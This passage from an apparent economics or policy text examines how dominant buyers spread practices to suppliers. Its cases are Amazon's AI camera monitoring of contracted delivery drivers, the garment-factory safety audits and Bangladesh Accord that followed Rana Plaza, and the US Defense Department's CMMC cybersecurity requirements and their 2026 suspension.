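Apple's robots work on the product, but a buyer can also require AI that monitors a contractor's staff, as Amazon does in the vans that deliver its packages. The vans carry Amazon's logo and the drivers wear its uniform, but the drivers work for other companies.

### How Amazon's delivery firms work

Since 2018 Amazon has hired small companies, which it calls delivery service partners, to deliver packages from its local warehouses. These firms hire and pay the drivers. By August 2024 they employed more than 275,000 drivers, according to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer*.

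Amazon decides much of how its delivery contractors operate. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026), which draws on thousands of pages of company records from a labour case, reports that Amazon assigns the packages and routes, approves new drivers, and picks which garages may change the oil in the contractors' vehicles. Amazon can also "deactivate" drivers, barring them from delivering its packages. A 2023 version of the contract binds contractors to any policy Amazon adopts later, so Amazon can add a rule or a device without negotiating.

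Battle-Tested Strategies, a delivery firm in Palmdale, California, had no customer except Amazon, so L in the compliance inequality was its whole profit. Its owner, Johnathon Ervin, says an Amazon manager ordered drivers out during a storm in 2023 although the roads were closed, and that the firm tried to obey because it feared losing the contract. Amazon ended the contract that year anyway, citing safety violations such as faulty brakes, which Ervin disputes. Amazon says its delivery contractors control their own operations and are free to take other customers.

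### What the cameras detect

Amazon began putting cameras made by Netradyne, a US company, in its US delivery vans in 2020 and expected to have them in nearly all its branded vans by April 2023. One camera faces the road and another faces the driver. Software looks for signs of distraction, unfastened seat belts, speeding, hard braking, missed stop signs and driving too close to the vehicle ahead. When it detects one, it gives the driver a spoken warning and uploads a video.

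Amazon says that nobody can watch live video, that the system doesn't record sound, and that the driver-facing camera turns off when the van has stood still for more than 30 seconds. Its privacy notice lists uses for the recordings besides coaching drivers: accident investigations, insurance disputes, legal proceedings and improvements to Amazon's maps and alerts.

A buyer can also expand what an installed camera monitors. Amazon once included mask wearing in a training video about the camera system, then dropped the plan to monitor it, according to *Amazon ditching plans to monitor delivery drivers for mask wearing*.

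Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021) reported that in March 2021 drivers had to sign a consent form or lose their jobs. Biometric Update's *Amazon sends thousands of US drivers biometric monitoring consent forms* puts the number of drivers at about 75,000. The form let Amazon confirm drivers' identity from their photographs and track their speed, braking, turns and following distance. Retail Systems' *Amazon drivers “forced to sign biometric consent form* quotes the wording, which made consent a condition of delivering for Amazon. This resembles a flow-down, except that the term reached individual employees rather than subcontractors. Drivers who objected could not settle the matter with their employers, because the employers had not chosen the camera.

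### From an alert to lost pay

An alert counts against the driver in a weekly evaluation, which can affect their bonus. Amazon also ranks each firm's drivers and shows the owner which ones rank lowest.

Amazon also rates the firm itself. Ervin testified that Amazon paid less per package if it rated the firm "fantastic" instead of "fantastic-plus". A firm with 30 vans that each deliver 200 packages a day would lose $300 a day, or about $110,000 a year, if its rate fell by 5 cents a package. The risk of such a loss gives the owner a strong reason to replace low-scoring drivers, whether or not the scores are fair. Amazon cut Ervin's rate in February 2023, after several weeks in which fewer than 95% of the firm's drivers followed Amazon's uniform rules.

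Some drivers say the cameras penalize them for things they didn't do. One heard an instruction to keep a safe distance whenever another car cut in front, according to a Vice report summarized in the AI Incident Database. Drivers told Eidelson that the system had flagged them for yawning or drinking water and could miss a seat belt hidden by a woman's breasts. A driver quoted in *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) had to pull over to take a sip of coffee. Amazon says that drivers and firms can dispute any alert they think is wrong.

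These complaints don't show how common false alerts are. Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs*, a marketing page, gives an alert accuracy of about 99%. If that means one alert in 100 is wrong, a driver who gets five alerts a day will get a wrong one about every 20 working days. Across 275,000 drivers, that would be 13,750 wrong alerts a day. The percentage also doesn't measure whether alerts are fair. When a car cuts in front of a van, the software correctly detects that the van is too close, but the driver still gets the blame.

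### Amazon's figures on collisions

Amazon tested the cameras from April to October 2020 on just over two million miles of delivery routes. It has since published other results.

| Change reported by Amazon | 2020 pilot | UK announcement, on the US rollout | 2023 statement, whole US network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | −48% | −48% | −35% |
| Stop-sign violations | −20% | −77% (includes traffic signals) | |
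| Driving without a seat belt | −60% | −60% | |
| Distracted driving | −45% | −75% | |

The accident and seat belt figures in the UK announcement are identical to those from the pilot, so they may come from the same data. Amazon's 2023 figure of 35% covers far more driving and is probably the better guide.

Two million miles is not a lot for measuring accidents. Suppose vans without cameras had 20 accidents over some distance and vans with cameras had 10 over the same distance. If the two groups were equally safe, chance would split 30 accidents at least that unevenly about one time in ten. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for 100 accidents against 52, but Amazon gave percentages without counts. The pilot also took place during the first months of the pandemic, when traffic was lighter. If Amazon compared the results with an earlier year, emptier roads would account for part of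 the drop.

The 2023 figure has a different weakness. At the same time, Amazon was improving its routing software and introducing electric vans with emergency braking and all-round cameras. Amazon testified to New York City's council in 2026 that the rate of serious crashes there had improved by 35.7% between 2024 and 2025, and credited this only "in part" to technology such as the cameras. Most of its vans had carried cameras since 2023, so something else may well have caused much of that improvement.

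Netradyne reports a 23% reduction in accidents within 12 months among European fleets that use its system. Cameras that warn a driver about a missed stop sign probably prevent some crashes. But the estimates of their effect range from 23% to 48%, and all come from the company that requires the cameras or the company that sells them.

### Injuries and delivery quotas

The work looks worse in injury data. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, examined injury reports that employers filed with the federal government.

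| Group | Injuries per 100 workers | Injuries that led to time off or lighter duties, per 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's delivery firms, New York City, 2023–24 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Large delivery warehouses, New York City, 2022–24 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| Courier industry, New York State, 2023 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| All private employers, United States, 2023 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Amazon reported no injuries to drivers in the city, while UPS and FedEx reported some. The comptroller thinks this is probably because Amazon doesn't employ its drivers directly. Anyone who looked only at Amazon's own filings would miss those drivers' injuries.

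The table can't show whether the cameras work. It includes strained backs, falls on stairs and dog bites, which a camera in a van doesn't prevent, and it doesn't compare the same firms before and after they got cameras. The comptroller also supports a bill to end Amazon's contractor system. The same report found more crashes with injuries near 14 of 18 new delivery warehouses, 12 of them Amazon's, but those counts cover all traffic. More vans can cause more crashes in a neighbourhood even if each van is safer.

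Amazon's published percentages don't separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of workload. Drivers told Eidelson that they sometimes had an average of two minutes per stop, and one stop can include several homes. Amazon denies that it sets fixed quotas and says that drivers finish the vast majority of routes on time or early. Suppose cameras cut crashes by 30%, but longer routes raise them by 15%. Crashes would then fall by about 20% (0.70 × 1.15 = 0.805). If Amazon had shortened the routes instead, the same cameras would seem to work better than they do.

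A driver who stops fully at every sign but still has to finish the route may make up the time outside the van by running up stairs or skipping breaks. Collisions could then fall while other injuries rose. A fair test would introduce cameras at randomly chosen warehouses, hold the number of stops constant, and count all injuries. Amazon has the data and the control over routes to run this test.

### Paying truckers to use cameras

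Amazon takes a different approach with the independent trucking companies that carry goods between its sites, offering them discounts on dashcams and a payment for each mile driven without a crash. The payment is 2 cents a mile for the first 50,000 miles and rises in steps to 5 cents after 300,000. If each rate applies only to the miles in its own band, a company that drives 400,000 miles without a crash earns $14,500. Amazon requires the company to share limited collision data, and resets its mileage to zero after a serious enough collision.

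Amazon requires its delivery firms to use the cameras but pays truckers to use them, probably because many truckers can carry freight for someone else. Offering payment is also a better test of the cameras' value than requiring them.

### Who answers for the drivers

Eidelson describes Amazon's contractor system as a "liability shield" against claims over road accidents and unpaid wages. José Huerta, a driver and union organizer, said that after an accident Amazon and the delivery firm "just blame each other" (Wuthmann, 2026, *NYC Council bill pits Amazon against Teamsters union in fight*).

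US authorities have come closest to deciding the matter in a case about Ervin's firm. Its drivers joined the Teamsters in 2023, and Ervin recognized the union, but Amazon refused to negotiate with it. In September 2024 a regional director of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law on unions, issued a complaint that treated Amazon as a joint employer, meaning it shared an employer's duties with Ervin. A second regional office reached the same view about one of Amazon's delivery firms, according to FreightWaves' *Second regional NLRB office rules that Amazon, delivery service partners employ drivers*. Both were early findings by regional staff, and the board itself had not ruled on either.

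In April 2026 the NLRB's new general counsel, who had represented Amazon in private practice, agreed to settle the Palmdale case. A judge approved the deal in May. About 84 workers were to get two weeks' pay each, and Amazon did not have to accept that it was a joint employer. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it’s a joint employer* estimates the payments would cost around $250,000. A letter from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats describes a second settlement in June that also spared Amazon joint-employer liability. The union asked to appeal the first settlement, and the NLRB's docket, *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*, lists that case as open, with its latest filings in July.

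The question therefore remains unanswered at the federal level. Even a ruling against Amazon would have covered only its duty to bargain with a union, and courts would still have had to decide who pays for a crash. New York City may act first, through a council bill that would make companies like Amazon employ their delivery workers directly. In November 2026 the bill had 35 co-sponsors, a majority, and the mayor had promised to sign it, but the council had not passed it. Amazon says the bill would endanger more than 5,000 jobs and might lead it to move deliveries out of the city.

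Joint-employer law can also give buyers a reason to avoid safety requirements. William Cowen, who ran the Palmdale case before the new general counsel took over, told Eidelson that a company that doesn't want to be a joint employer should "stop sticking your nose in another employer's business". A buyer could follow that advice by removing the cameras but keeping the quotas. Direct employment would remove that incentive, because Amazon would be responsible for the drivers whether or not it monitored them.

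### Auditors and lawyers

Clients of professional firms have more often used AI as an argument for lower fees. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the accounting group KPMG had told its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings from AI and threatened to find another auditor if it refused. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG left the choice of software to Grant Thornton.

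Grant Thornton still has to sign the audit opinion and take responsibility for it. Auditing standards and regulators provide the quality checks, but these checks have gaps. In 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they generally did not measure how automated tools affected audit quality.

In 2024 the American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers remain responsible for work done with generative AI and must check it as thoroughly as the task requires. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend, so any time AI saves should lower the client's bill. They normally can't charge for learning to use an AI tool, but they may be able to if the client asked for that particular tool.

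A fee cut can also discourage checking. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours, and AI reduces it to 60 hours plus 20 hours of checking. A 20% fee cut would still cover all 80 hours. But if the client has heard that AI saves 40% and insists on paying 40% less, the firm must either do the checking at its own expense or skip it and risk errors.

### When the contractor can't correct the AI

Amazon's delivery firms can't replace the camera or change what triggers an alert, whereas an auditor that finds its software unreliable can replace it or do the work by hand. The delivery firms can only dispute individual alerts with Amazon, which chose the system.

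This affects how carefully the buyer sets up the system. Suppose a more sensitive setting produces 100 extra alerts about real dangers and 900 false ones. If each real alert saves Amazon $20 in accident costs and each false one costs a driver or a firm $5 in lost pay, Amazon would gain $2,000 by choosing that setting, even though drivers and firms would lose $4,500. If the contract made Amazon repay those losses, Amazon would have a reason to choose a less sensitive setting or buy a better camera.

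## Factory safety rules in the clothing trade

Amazon saves money when its vans crash less often. A clothing brand gains less from a fire door in a supplier's factory, because the door protects people who work for someone else. The brand mainly has its reputation at stake, and a reassuring inspection report may protect that as effectively as a safer building would. The clothing trade is therefore a test of whether buyers can spread a practice that mainly benefits workers rather than the buyer or the supplier.

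### Nike's code of conduct and its audits

A *code of conduct* is a buyer's list of rules for suppliers on matters such as pay, working hours, child labour and safety. A *social audit* is an inspection to see whether a factory follows the code. Nike wrote its code in 1992, after years of criticism over conditions in its suppliers' factories, and required every supplier to sign it. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) used Nike's records on more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries to examine what the audits had achieved.

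Nike's main audit took 48 hours, spread over several days. The company's own compliance staff announced it in advance and scored the factory on more than 80 items. A score of 100 meant full compliance. On their first audit, 575 factories averaged 65, with scores ranging from about 20 to 90. Local compliance managers also gave each supplier a grade from A to D, based on everything Nike knew about it.

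Nike's audit scores and supplier grades give conflicting evidence about whether conditions improved. The 117 factories that Nike audited at least twice averaged 64 the first time and 70 the second. But of 763 suppliers with more than one grade, 42% kept the same grade, 36% got a worse one and 22% got a better one. In interviews, Nike's compliance staff said factories had learned to prepare their documents for the audit, and perhaps to coach their workers, while local managers graded what they saw on the factory floor. Nike was also becoming more demanding, so some of the lower grades may reflect stricter marking. Even so, if audits alone were enough, one would expect more grades to rise than fall after years of them. Other companies had similar trouble. *Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, cites several studies that found major labour and environmental violations persisting at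 exporters under private monitoring.

Dependence on a buyer was not enough to secure compliance, as factories that sold most of their output to Nike scored worse than those that sold it less. Locke and colleagues estimated that a factory working only for Nike would score 4 to 9 points lower than one that did hardly any work for it, depending on which other factors they included. They suggest that brands auditing the same factory reinforce each other, and compliance managers told them that brands did share information informally.

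A factory's buyers can also set conflicting rules. By 2003 there were more than 1,000 corporate codes, some so detailed that factories moved their fire extinguishers depending on whose auditor was coming. A *third-party assessment*, a check by someone other than the buyer or the supplier, could replace these separate visits. The US government uses such checks for defence contractors' cybersecurity. But an auditing firm that depends on brands and factories for its fees has a reason to please them.

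Factories that Nike staff visited more often had higher scores, even when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. Some of the other visitors were helping factories introduce lean manufacturing, which cuts waste and trains workers to stop the line when they see a defect. These factories needed less overtime because they could schedule work better, and they didn't want to lose workers they had trained. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) later examined more than 300 of Nike's clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Violations of labour standards, mainly on wages and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points at factories that adopted lean manufacturing, but health and safety did not improve.

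That difference fits the compliance inequality. A factory that needs less overtime saves money, so b, the supplier's own benefit, is substantial. An extra staircase brings the owner almost nothing in a year without a fire, so the incentive to build one comes mostly from the threat of lost orders.

### Rana Plaza and the Bangladesh Accord

On April 24, 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Bangladesh that housed several garment factories, collapsed. At least 1,138 people died, according to the International Accord, the safety programme that grew out of the disaster. Scott Nova of the Worker Rights Consortium, quoted by the global union federation IndustriALL, said inspectors working under voluntary schemes had made many visits to the Rana Plaza factories and to the Tazreen factory, where an earlier fire had killed workers. Locke and colleagues had noted that many auditors were recent graduates whose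 main qualification was a foreign language or a commitment to labour rights. Such auditors could check a payroll but could hardly judge whether a building was structurally sound.

Unions and campaigners had already proposed a binding agreement. Gap took part in the talks, but in October 2012 announced that it would continue with its own monitoring instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group. The Rana Plaza factory collapse changed what brands would accept. The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) is dated May 13, less than three weeks after the collapse, and more than 200 brands eventually signed it. It was a five-year contract between the brands and two union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Essex Court Chambers (2018), a group of London barristers, describe it as almost entirely separate from Bangladeshi law and public international law,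 so it didn't depend on state inspectors.

| Stage | What the 2013 contract required |
|---|---|
| Inspection | A safety inspector independent of brands, unions and factories directs the inspections and decides when they take place. |
| Report | The factory, its buyers and worker representatives get the report within two weeks, and the public within six. |
| Repairs | The brands make the factory carry out the inspector's repairs by fixed dates. |
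| Closure for repairs | The brands make the factory keep its workers on and pay them for up to six months. |
| Refusal by the factory | Each brand warns the factory and, if that fails, stops buying from it. |
| Dispute | A committee of brands and unions, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, decides within 21 days. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, which courts in the brand's home country can enforce. |

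The brands paid for the inspections and training in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. Factories had to make the repairs, but the brands had to agree commercial terms that made the repairs "financially feasible", or help in another way, such as with a loan. The brands also promised to keep orders at their more important factories at or above the previous year's level for two years, provided the business was commercially viable.

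A joint threat is much stronger than separate ones. Suppose a factory has $10 million in yearly sales and a 10% profit margin, and repairs would cost it $100,000 a year for five years. A brand that buys 8% of its output can threaten only $80,000 of yearly profit, so the factory would not make the repairs for that brand alone. If eight such brands would all have to leave, $640,000 is at stake, and the factory should comply if it sees at least a 16% chance that they will go. Brands that are too small to dominate the factory alone can therefore act together as a dominant buyer. The contract also makes the threat more believable, because a brand that kept buying from the factory would be breaking its agreement with the unions.

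To enforce that agreement, the unions brought two arbitration cases in The Hague against global fashion brands, according to the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021). They alleged that the brands had failed to make some factories carry out repairs and had failed to negotiate terms that made the repairs affordable. Both cases were settled, so no tribunal decided how much a brand must contribute.

### Repairs and the agreement's standing in 2026

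The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council has run factory safety inspections in Bangladesh since 2020. According to its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), by June 30, 2026, inspectors had found 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories then covered and had verified that 81% of them were corrected. Problems with escape routes accounted for 25,559 of the hazards and affected 1,713 of the factories. Inspectors found more than a third of all the hazards only in follow-up inspections. Unlike a barcode printed on a package, a safety fix may not last, because a factory can block an exit again the week after the inspector leaves.

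More than ten years after the Rana Plaza collapse, only 665 of about 1,800 factories had completed all the repairs from their first inspection, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. Industry leaders blamed staff shortages, slow follow-up inspections, and new requirements such as boiler safety.

Factories under government supervision had made less progress, completing 54% of their safety work on average. The Daily Star's *10 years after Rana Plaza disaster* (2023) takes this figure from a study by the Centre for Policy Dialogue, a Bangladeshi think tank. The gap fits with the brands' pressure having worked, but factories that sell to large foreign brands probably also have more money for repairs. The number of repairs also doesn't show how many deaths they prevented.

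The inspectors' independence is now in dispute. The council took over after Bangladesh's highest court ended the Accord's own operation there, and the factory owners' association has seats on it. In February 2025, labour groups that had witnessed the original Accord warned that conditions could "backslide into disaster" because of the owners' influence, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh labour groups warn factory safety risks backsliding into disaster*. The share of hazards corrected doesn't show whether inspectors are independent, because a more lenient council could report the same percentage by looking less hard for new hazards.

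Brands have stayed with the agreement. On September 30, 2026, 248 were taking part in Bangladesh, where the programme covered 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page. A record 300 had signed across Bangladesh and Pakistan, and they bought about $26 billion of goods a year from the two countries. The current contract took effect in November 2023 for three years and then renews automatically for another three, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023), so brands don't have to renegotiate it until near the end of the decade. Joining is still voluntary, however, and IndustriALL reports that four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, said they would not sign the renewed agreement there.

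### A randomized trial of safety committees

Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with 29 clothing companies to measure what buyers' enforcement adds. The companies belonged to the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a separate group of North American buyers that included Walmart and Target. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh had passed a law requiring factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. The trial covered 84 factories that supplied the Alliance's members. The Alliance enforced the law at 41 of them, chosen at random, and the other 43 served as the comparison group.

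In *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau found that enforcement significantly improved compliance with the law. It also improved safety indicators, including physical conditions in the factories and workers' awareness of hazards, though Boudreau calls the gain in safety "small but statistically significant". She found no negative effects on wages, employment or labour productivity. All 84 factories were subject to the same law, so the gains came from enforcing it.

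The trial was too small to rule out a modest fall in productivity. If changes in productivity had a standard deviation of 20% across factories, a simple comparison of 41 factories with 43 would miss a real fall of 5% about four times out of five. A committee mainly takes up its members' time, so a large fall was unlikely anyway, and the result is little evidence of what sprinklers or stronger columns would cost.

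Well-managed factories accounted for the gains. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Pressure alone did not enable factories to run a useful committee, just as it did not get the small Canadian suppliers to plan to do more with their electronic orders than print them out. This is a serious limit because badly managed factories are probably among the more dangerous ones.

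### Winners and losers in Costa Rica

Workers can also lose when buyers impose higher standards, even if conditions improve at the affected factories. In *Responsible Sourcing?*, Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022) studied what happened in Costa Rica when multinationals introduced such standards for their suppliers. The standards can include minimum wages, limits on working hours and safety rules.

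Salaries rose for low-paid workers at the affected suppliers. But those suppliers' sales and employment fell, and low-wage workers came to make up a smaller share of their staff. This is almost the reverse of the growth of Costa Rican firms when they first sold to a multinational. The likely reason for the decline is that higher standards raise a supplier's costs, so its customers buy less. People who would have worked there then look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes down pay at firms that the standards don't cover. Prices in the country can rise too.

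The study used its results in an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. About a third of low-wage workers had worked at the affected suppliers, and they gained significantly. Most low-wage workers in the country lost, through lower wages and higher prices. The finding of gains rests on data about real firms, while the finding of losses also depends on the model's assumptions about how workers and prices respond.

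The study covers labour standards in general, but wage floors and safety rules differ in how their costs relate to their benefits. A wage floor raises a factory's costs by as much as it raises pay, whereas an inexpensive repair may save many lives. Boudreau's trial found no loss of jobs from safety committees, but it looked only at the factories themselves and so could not detect harm to workers elsewhere. A fair assessment of a safety rule should include those workers, which an audit of the supplier cannot do.

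### Low prices, short deadlines and safety

Critics of the brands argue that buyers undermine their own safety rules by demanding low prices and fast delivery. The Clean Clothes Campaign complained that Gap's plan for monitoring its own suppliers included no commitment to pay prices that would let them operate responsibly. industriAll Europe, a federation of European unions, still campaigns against what it calls unfair purchasing practices. Fashions change quickly, so brands often give factories short contracts or small orders. A factory with a rush order may run long shifts or stack cartons in front of an exit. Amazon's drivers describe a similar conflict between the cameras that check their driving and the number of stops on their routes.

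In the earlier example, repairs cost the factory $100,000 a year, or 1% of its sales. Brands could cover this by paying 5 cents more for a $5 shirt, which is a small increase. But if their purchasing departments negotiate a 3% price cut in the same year, the factory loses $300,000 in revenue and still has to pay for the repairs.

A brand that wants to help pay for a factory's repairs also risks subsidizing its competitors. If it buys 8% of the factory's output and the other buyers refuse to contribute, it would have to pay 12.5% more for its clothes to cover the repairs, while its competitors would benefit from the safer factory without paying. The 2013 Accord solved this problem for inspections by charging every brand according to how much it bought. But it left each brand to negotiate its own repair terms with the factory, an arrangement that was easier to evade than a shared formula would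 have been.

One reply to the critics is that safety rules that apply to every factory let them all raise prices together. That works as long as brands can't easily buy elsewhere. But Bangladeshi factories compete with factories in countries the agreement doesn't cover, and the brands' promise to maintain their orders lasted only two years. Locke and colleagues argue instead that buyers should help suppliers become more efficient and build longer relationships with them. Later evidence from Nike's suppliers supports this for pay and working hours, but not for safety.

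The conflict is likely to worsen after Bangladesh's latest wage increase. On November 25, 2026, after weeks of protests, the country approved a 36% rise in the minimum wage for garment workers, to about $138 a month, according to AsiaOne's *Bangladesh minimum wage hike misses garment worker demands, sparks fresh protests* (2026). Workers had wanted it doubled. Brands in ACT, a wage initiative they run with IndustriALL, had supported a higher minimum, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh minimum wage* (2026). If wages are a fifth of a factory's costs and all wages rise by 36%, its total costs rise by about 7%, far more than the repairs in the example would add. Unless the brands pay more for their clothes, many factories will have a strong reason to put off repairs.

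## Cybersecurity conditions in supplier contracts

It is harder for an outsider to tell whether a supplier's computers are secure than to see whether a factory exit is blocked. For years the US Defense Department mostly relied on suppliers' signed statements that they were protecting its data, a practice called self-attestation. Auditors found that many of these statements were wrong, so the department designed a system of outside checks. It suspended that system in July 2026, four months before most of the checks were due to start.

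### What contractors promised and what auditors found

The Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Many of them hold *controlled unclassified information*, which the government requires them to protect even though it is not secret. Since 2017, those that do have had to follow a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which contains 110 requirements on matters such as staff training and two-factor login.

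A supplier has limited reasons of its own to spend money on cybersecurity. If hackers steal the design of a weapon part, most of the harm falls on the armed forces. Claiming to meet security requirements also costs far less than meeting them, and for eight years the government rarely checked, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

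A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were not meeting many of the requirements, including some of the most basic. In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) took this as proof that self-certification was not enough. In 2022 the department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

These samples are small, and a contractor is in violation if it misses even one of the 110 requirements. A company with an independent 98% chance of meeting each requirement would have only an 11% chance of meeting them all, so the 2022 result doesn't show that the ten contractors were careless. The 2019 finding is more worrying because basic protections were missing.

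### The three levels

In a law for the 2020 fiscal year, Congress told the Department of Defense to build a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few new security requirements for most firms and mainly checked compliance with existing ones. After companies complained about the cost and complexity of the first version, the department simplified it. Schoemaker reports that the revision cut the number of suppliers needing an outside audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

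| Level | What the supplier handles | Security requirements | Planned check | Check during the 2026 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | Outside assessment every three years if the information is defence-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment every three years |
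| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Assessment by the department's own staff every three years | None under CMMC |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2 it can pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days.

In an outside assessment, a third-party assessment organization examines the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. In a self-assessment, the company judges its own compliance with the same 110 requirements and enters the result in a government database.

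The contractor hires and pays the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in clothing-factory audits. CMMC has some protection against this. A private accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorizes the assessors and can hear appeals, and the department checks each assessor's own computer systems first. An assessor that loses its authorization can no longer do CMMC assessments.

### Start dates, costs and a shortage of assessors

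The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Self-assessments started on November 10, 2025. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to follow on November 10, 2026, and Level 3 assessments a year later. From November 2028, CMMC would have applied to all the contracts it covered.

The official estimate for a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 is about $102,000. About $31,000 goes to the assessor, and the rest is mostly the company's own preparation and paperwork. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security itself because contractors should have been paying for that since 2017. The federal Small Business Administration puts the total at up to $594,000.

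Spread over three years, the official estimate is $34,000 a year, which is the profit on $340,000 of sales at a 10% margin. The SBA's figure is $198,000 a year, or the profit on almost $2 million of sales. A small machine shop that sells $1 million of parts a year to the military could afford the assessment. If it also had to rebuild its network at the SBA's upper figure, it would do better to drop the work, and the department would lose a supplier, perhaps a low-priced one.

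A new supplier may have to pay for all this before it can compete for its first defence contract, whereas established contractors can often recover part of the cost through their existing work. The department would not promise to reimburse repeat assessments.

Assessors were also scarce. By December 2025 The Cyber AB had authorized 92 assessment organizations, and there were 633 certified assessors. If 78,085 suppliers each need an assessment every three years, there would be about 26,000 assessments a year, or 41 for every assessor. If assessors work in teams of three, each would take part in more than 120 a year. The phases would have spread out the first wave, and less qualified staff can help, but a long queue still seems likely.

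Officials told GAO that they could manage such problems by waiving the assessments. GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme, and recommended that the department plan for a shortage instead. The department agreed in March 2026, four months before it suspended the outside assessments.

### How Level 2 spread to subcontractors

Under the US Department of Defense's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a contractor that shares protected information with a subcontractor must also pass on the security requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) notes that Level 2 covers subcontractors whose systems store, process or transmit the information. The CMMC requirements spread further than the department intended, whereas carmakers' electronic ordering often stopped at tier-one suppliers.

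The department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1. According to CSIS, large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work did not currently involve protected information. The contractors were unsure whether they would need to share such information later, and a mistake could put them in breach of their own contracts.

Requiring a subcontractor to be ready to handle protected information protects the large contractor at little cost, because the subcontractor pays for the preparation. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the subcontractor will ever need the information, and that being unprepared would then cost the large contractor $500,000. The requirement is worth $10,000 to the large contractor but costs the subcontractor at least $102,000. If the large contractor had to pay, it would wait until it needed to share the information.

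Government offices also label too much information as protected, so clearer rules on what counts would help. Some of these offices added Level 2 assessments to their requests for bids in 2026, before the November start date.

### The pause of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase of its cyber certification programme (Department of War, 2026). Under Secretary Michael Duffey said the suspension would remove "paralyzing costs" while keeping a strict security baseline. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes the suspension memo, in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to bring in more suppliers quickly.

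Contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts and new requests for bids, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The 110 requirements stayed in force, and the Department of War now enforces them through self-assessments and a limited number of checks by its own staff.

The pause therefore saves contractors less than the talk of paralyzing costs suggests. Schoemaker cites estimates from a draft of the rule that a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year and an outside assessment with certification about $37,000. The difference of $22,700 a year is a real saving for a small firm, but a firm that still has to buy new systems and hire security staff may not notice it much.

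Contractors' comments are further evidence that much of the burden came from security rules that the department has kept. The department asked for views on the programme and received more than 1,100 responses, Davies told DefenseScoop. *Federal News Network* obtained internal summaries of 997 of them. According to *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, respondents often complained about software licences, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect. Some also objected to the price of outside assessments.

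The Cyber AB, which has an interest in the programme's survival, defended outside assessment but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and making assessors more consistent.

By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). These included better labelling of protected information, credit for work done under other security standards and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had approved none of them by the end of the month.

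Companies that prepared early may regret it most. Contractors that paid for a certificate in 2025 hoped to win work from competitors without one, but the department removed that advantage by suspending Phase II. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that officials would not rule out cancelling CMMC altogether. If the department announces a new start date, more contractors will probably wait to see whether it keeps that date.

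### What a false statement can cost

While the outside checks are suspended, the main deterrent to lying is the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes recklessly ignoring the truth. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%.

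In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million. According to the Justice Department, the company reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The whistleblower received $851,000.

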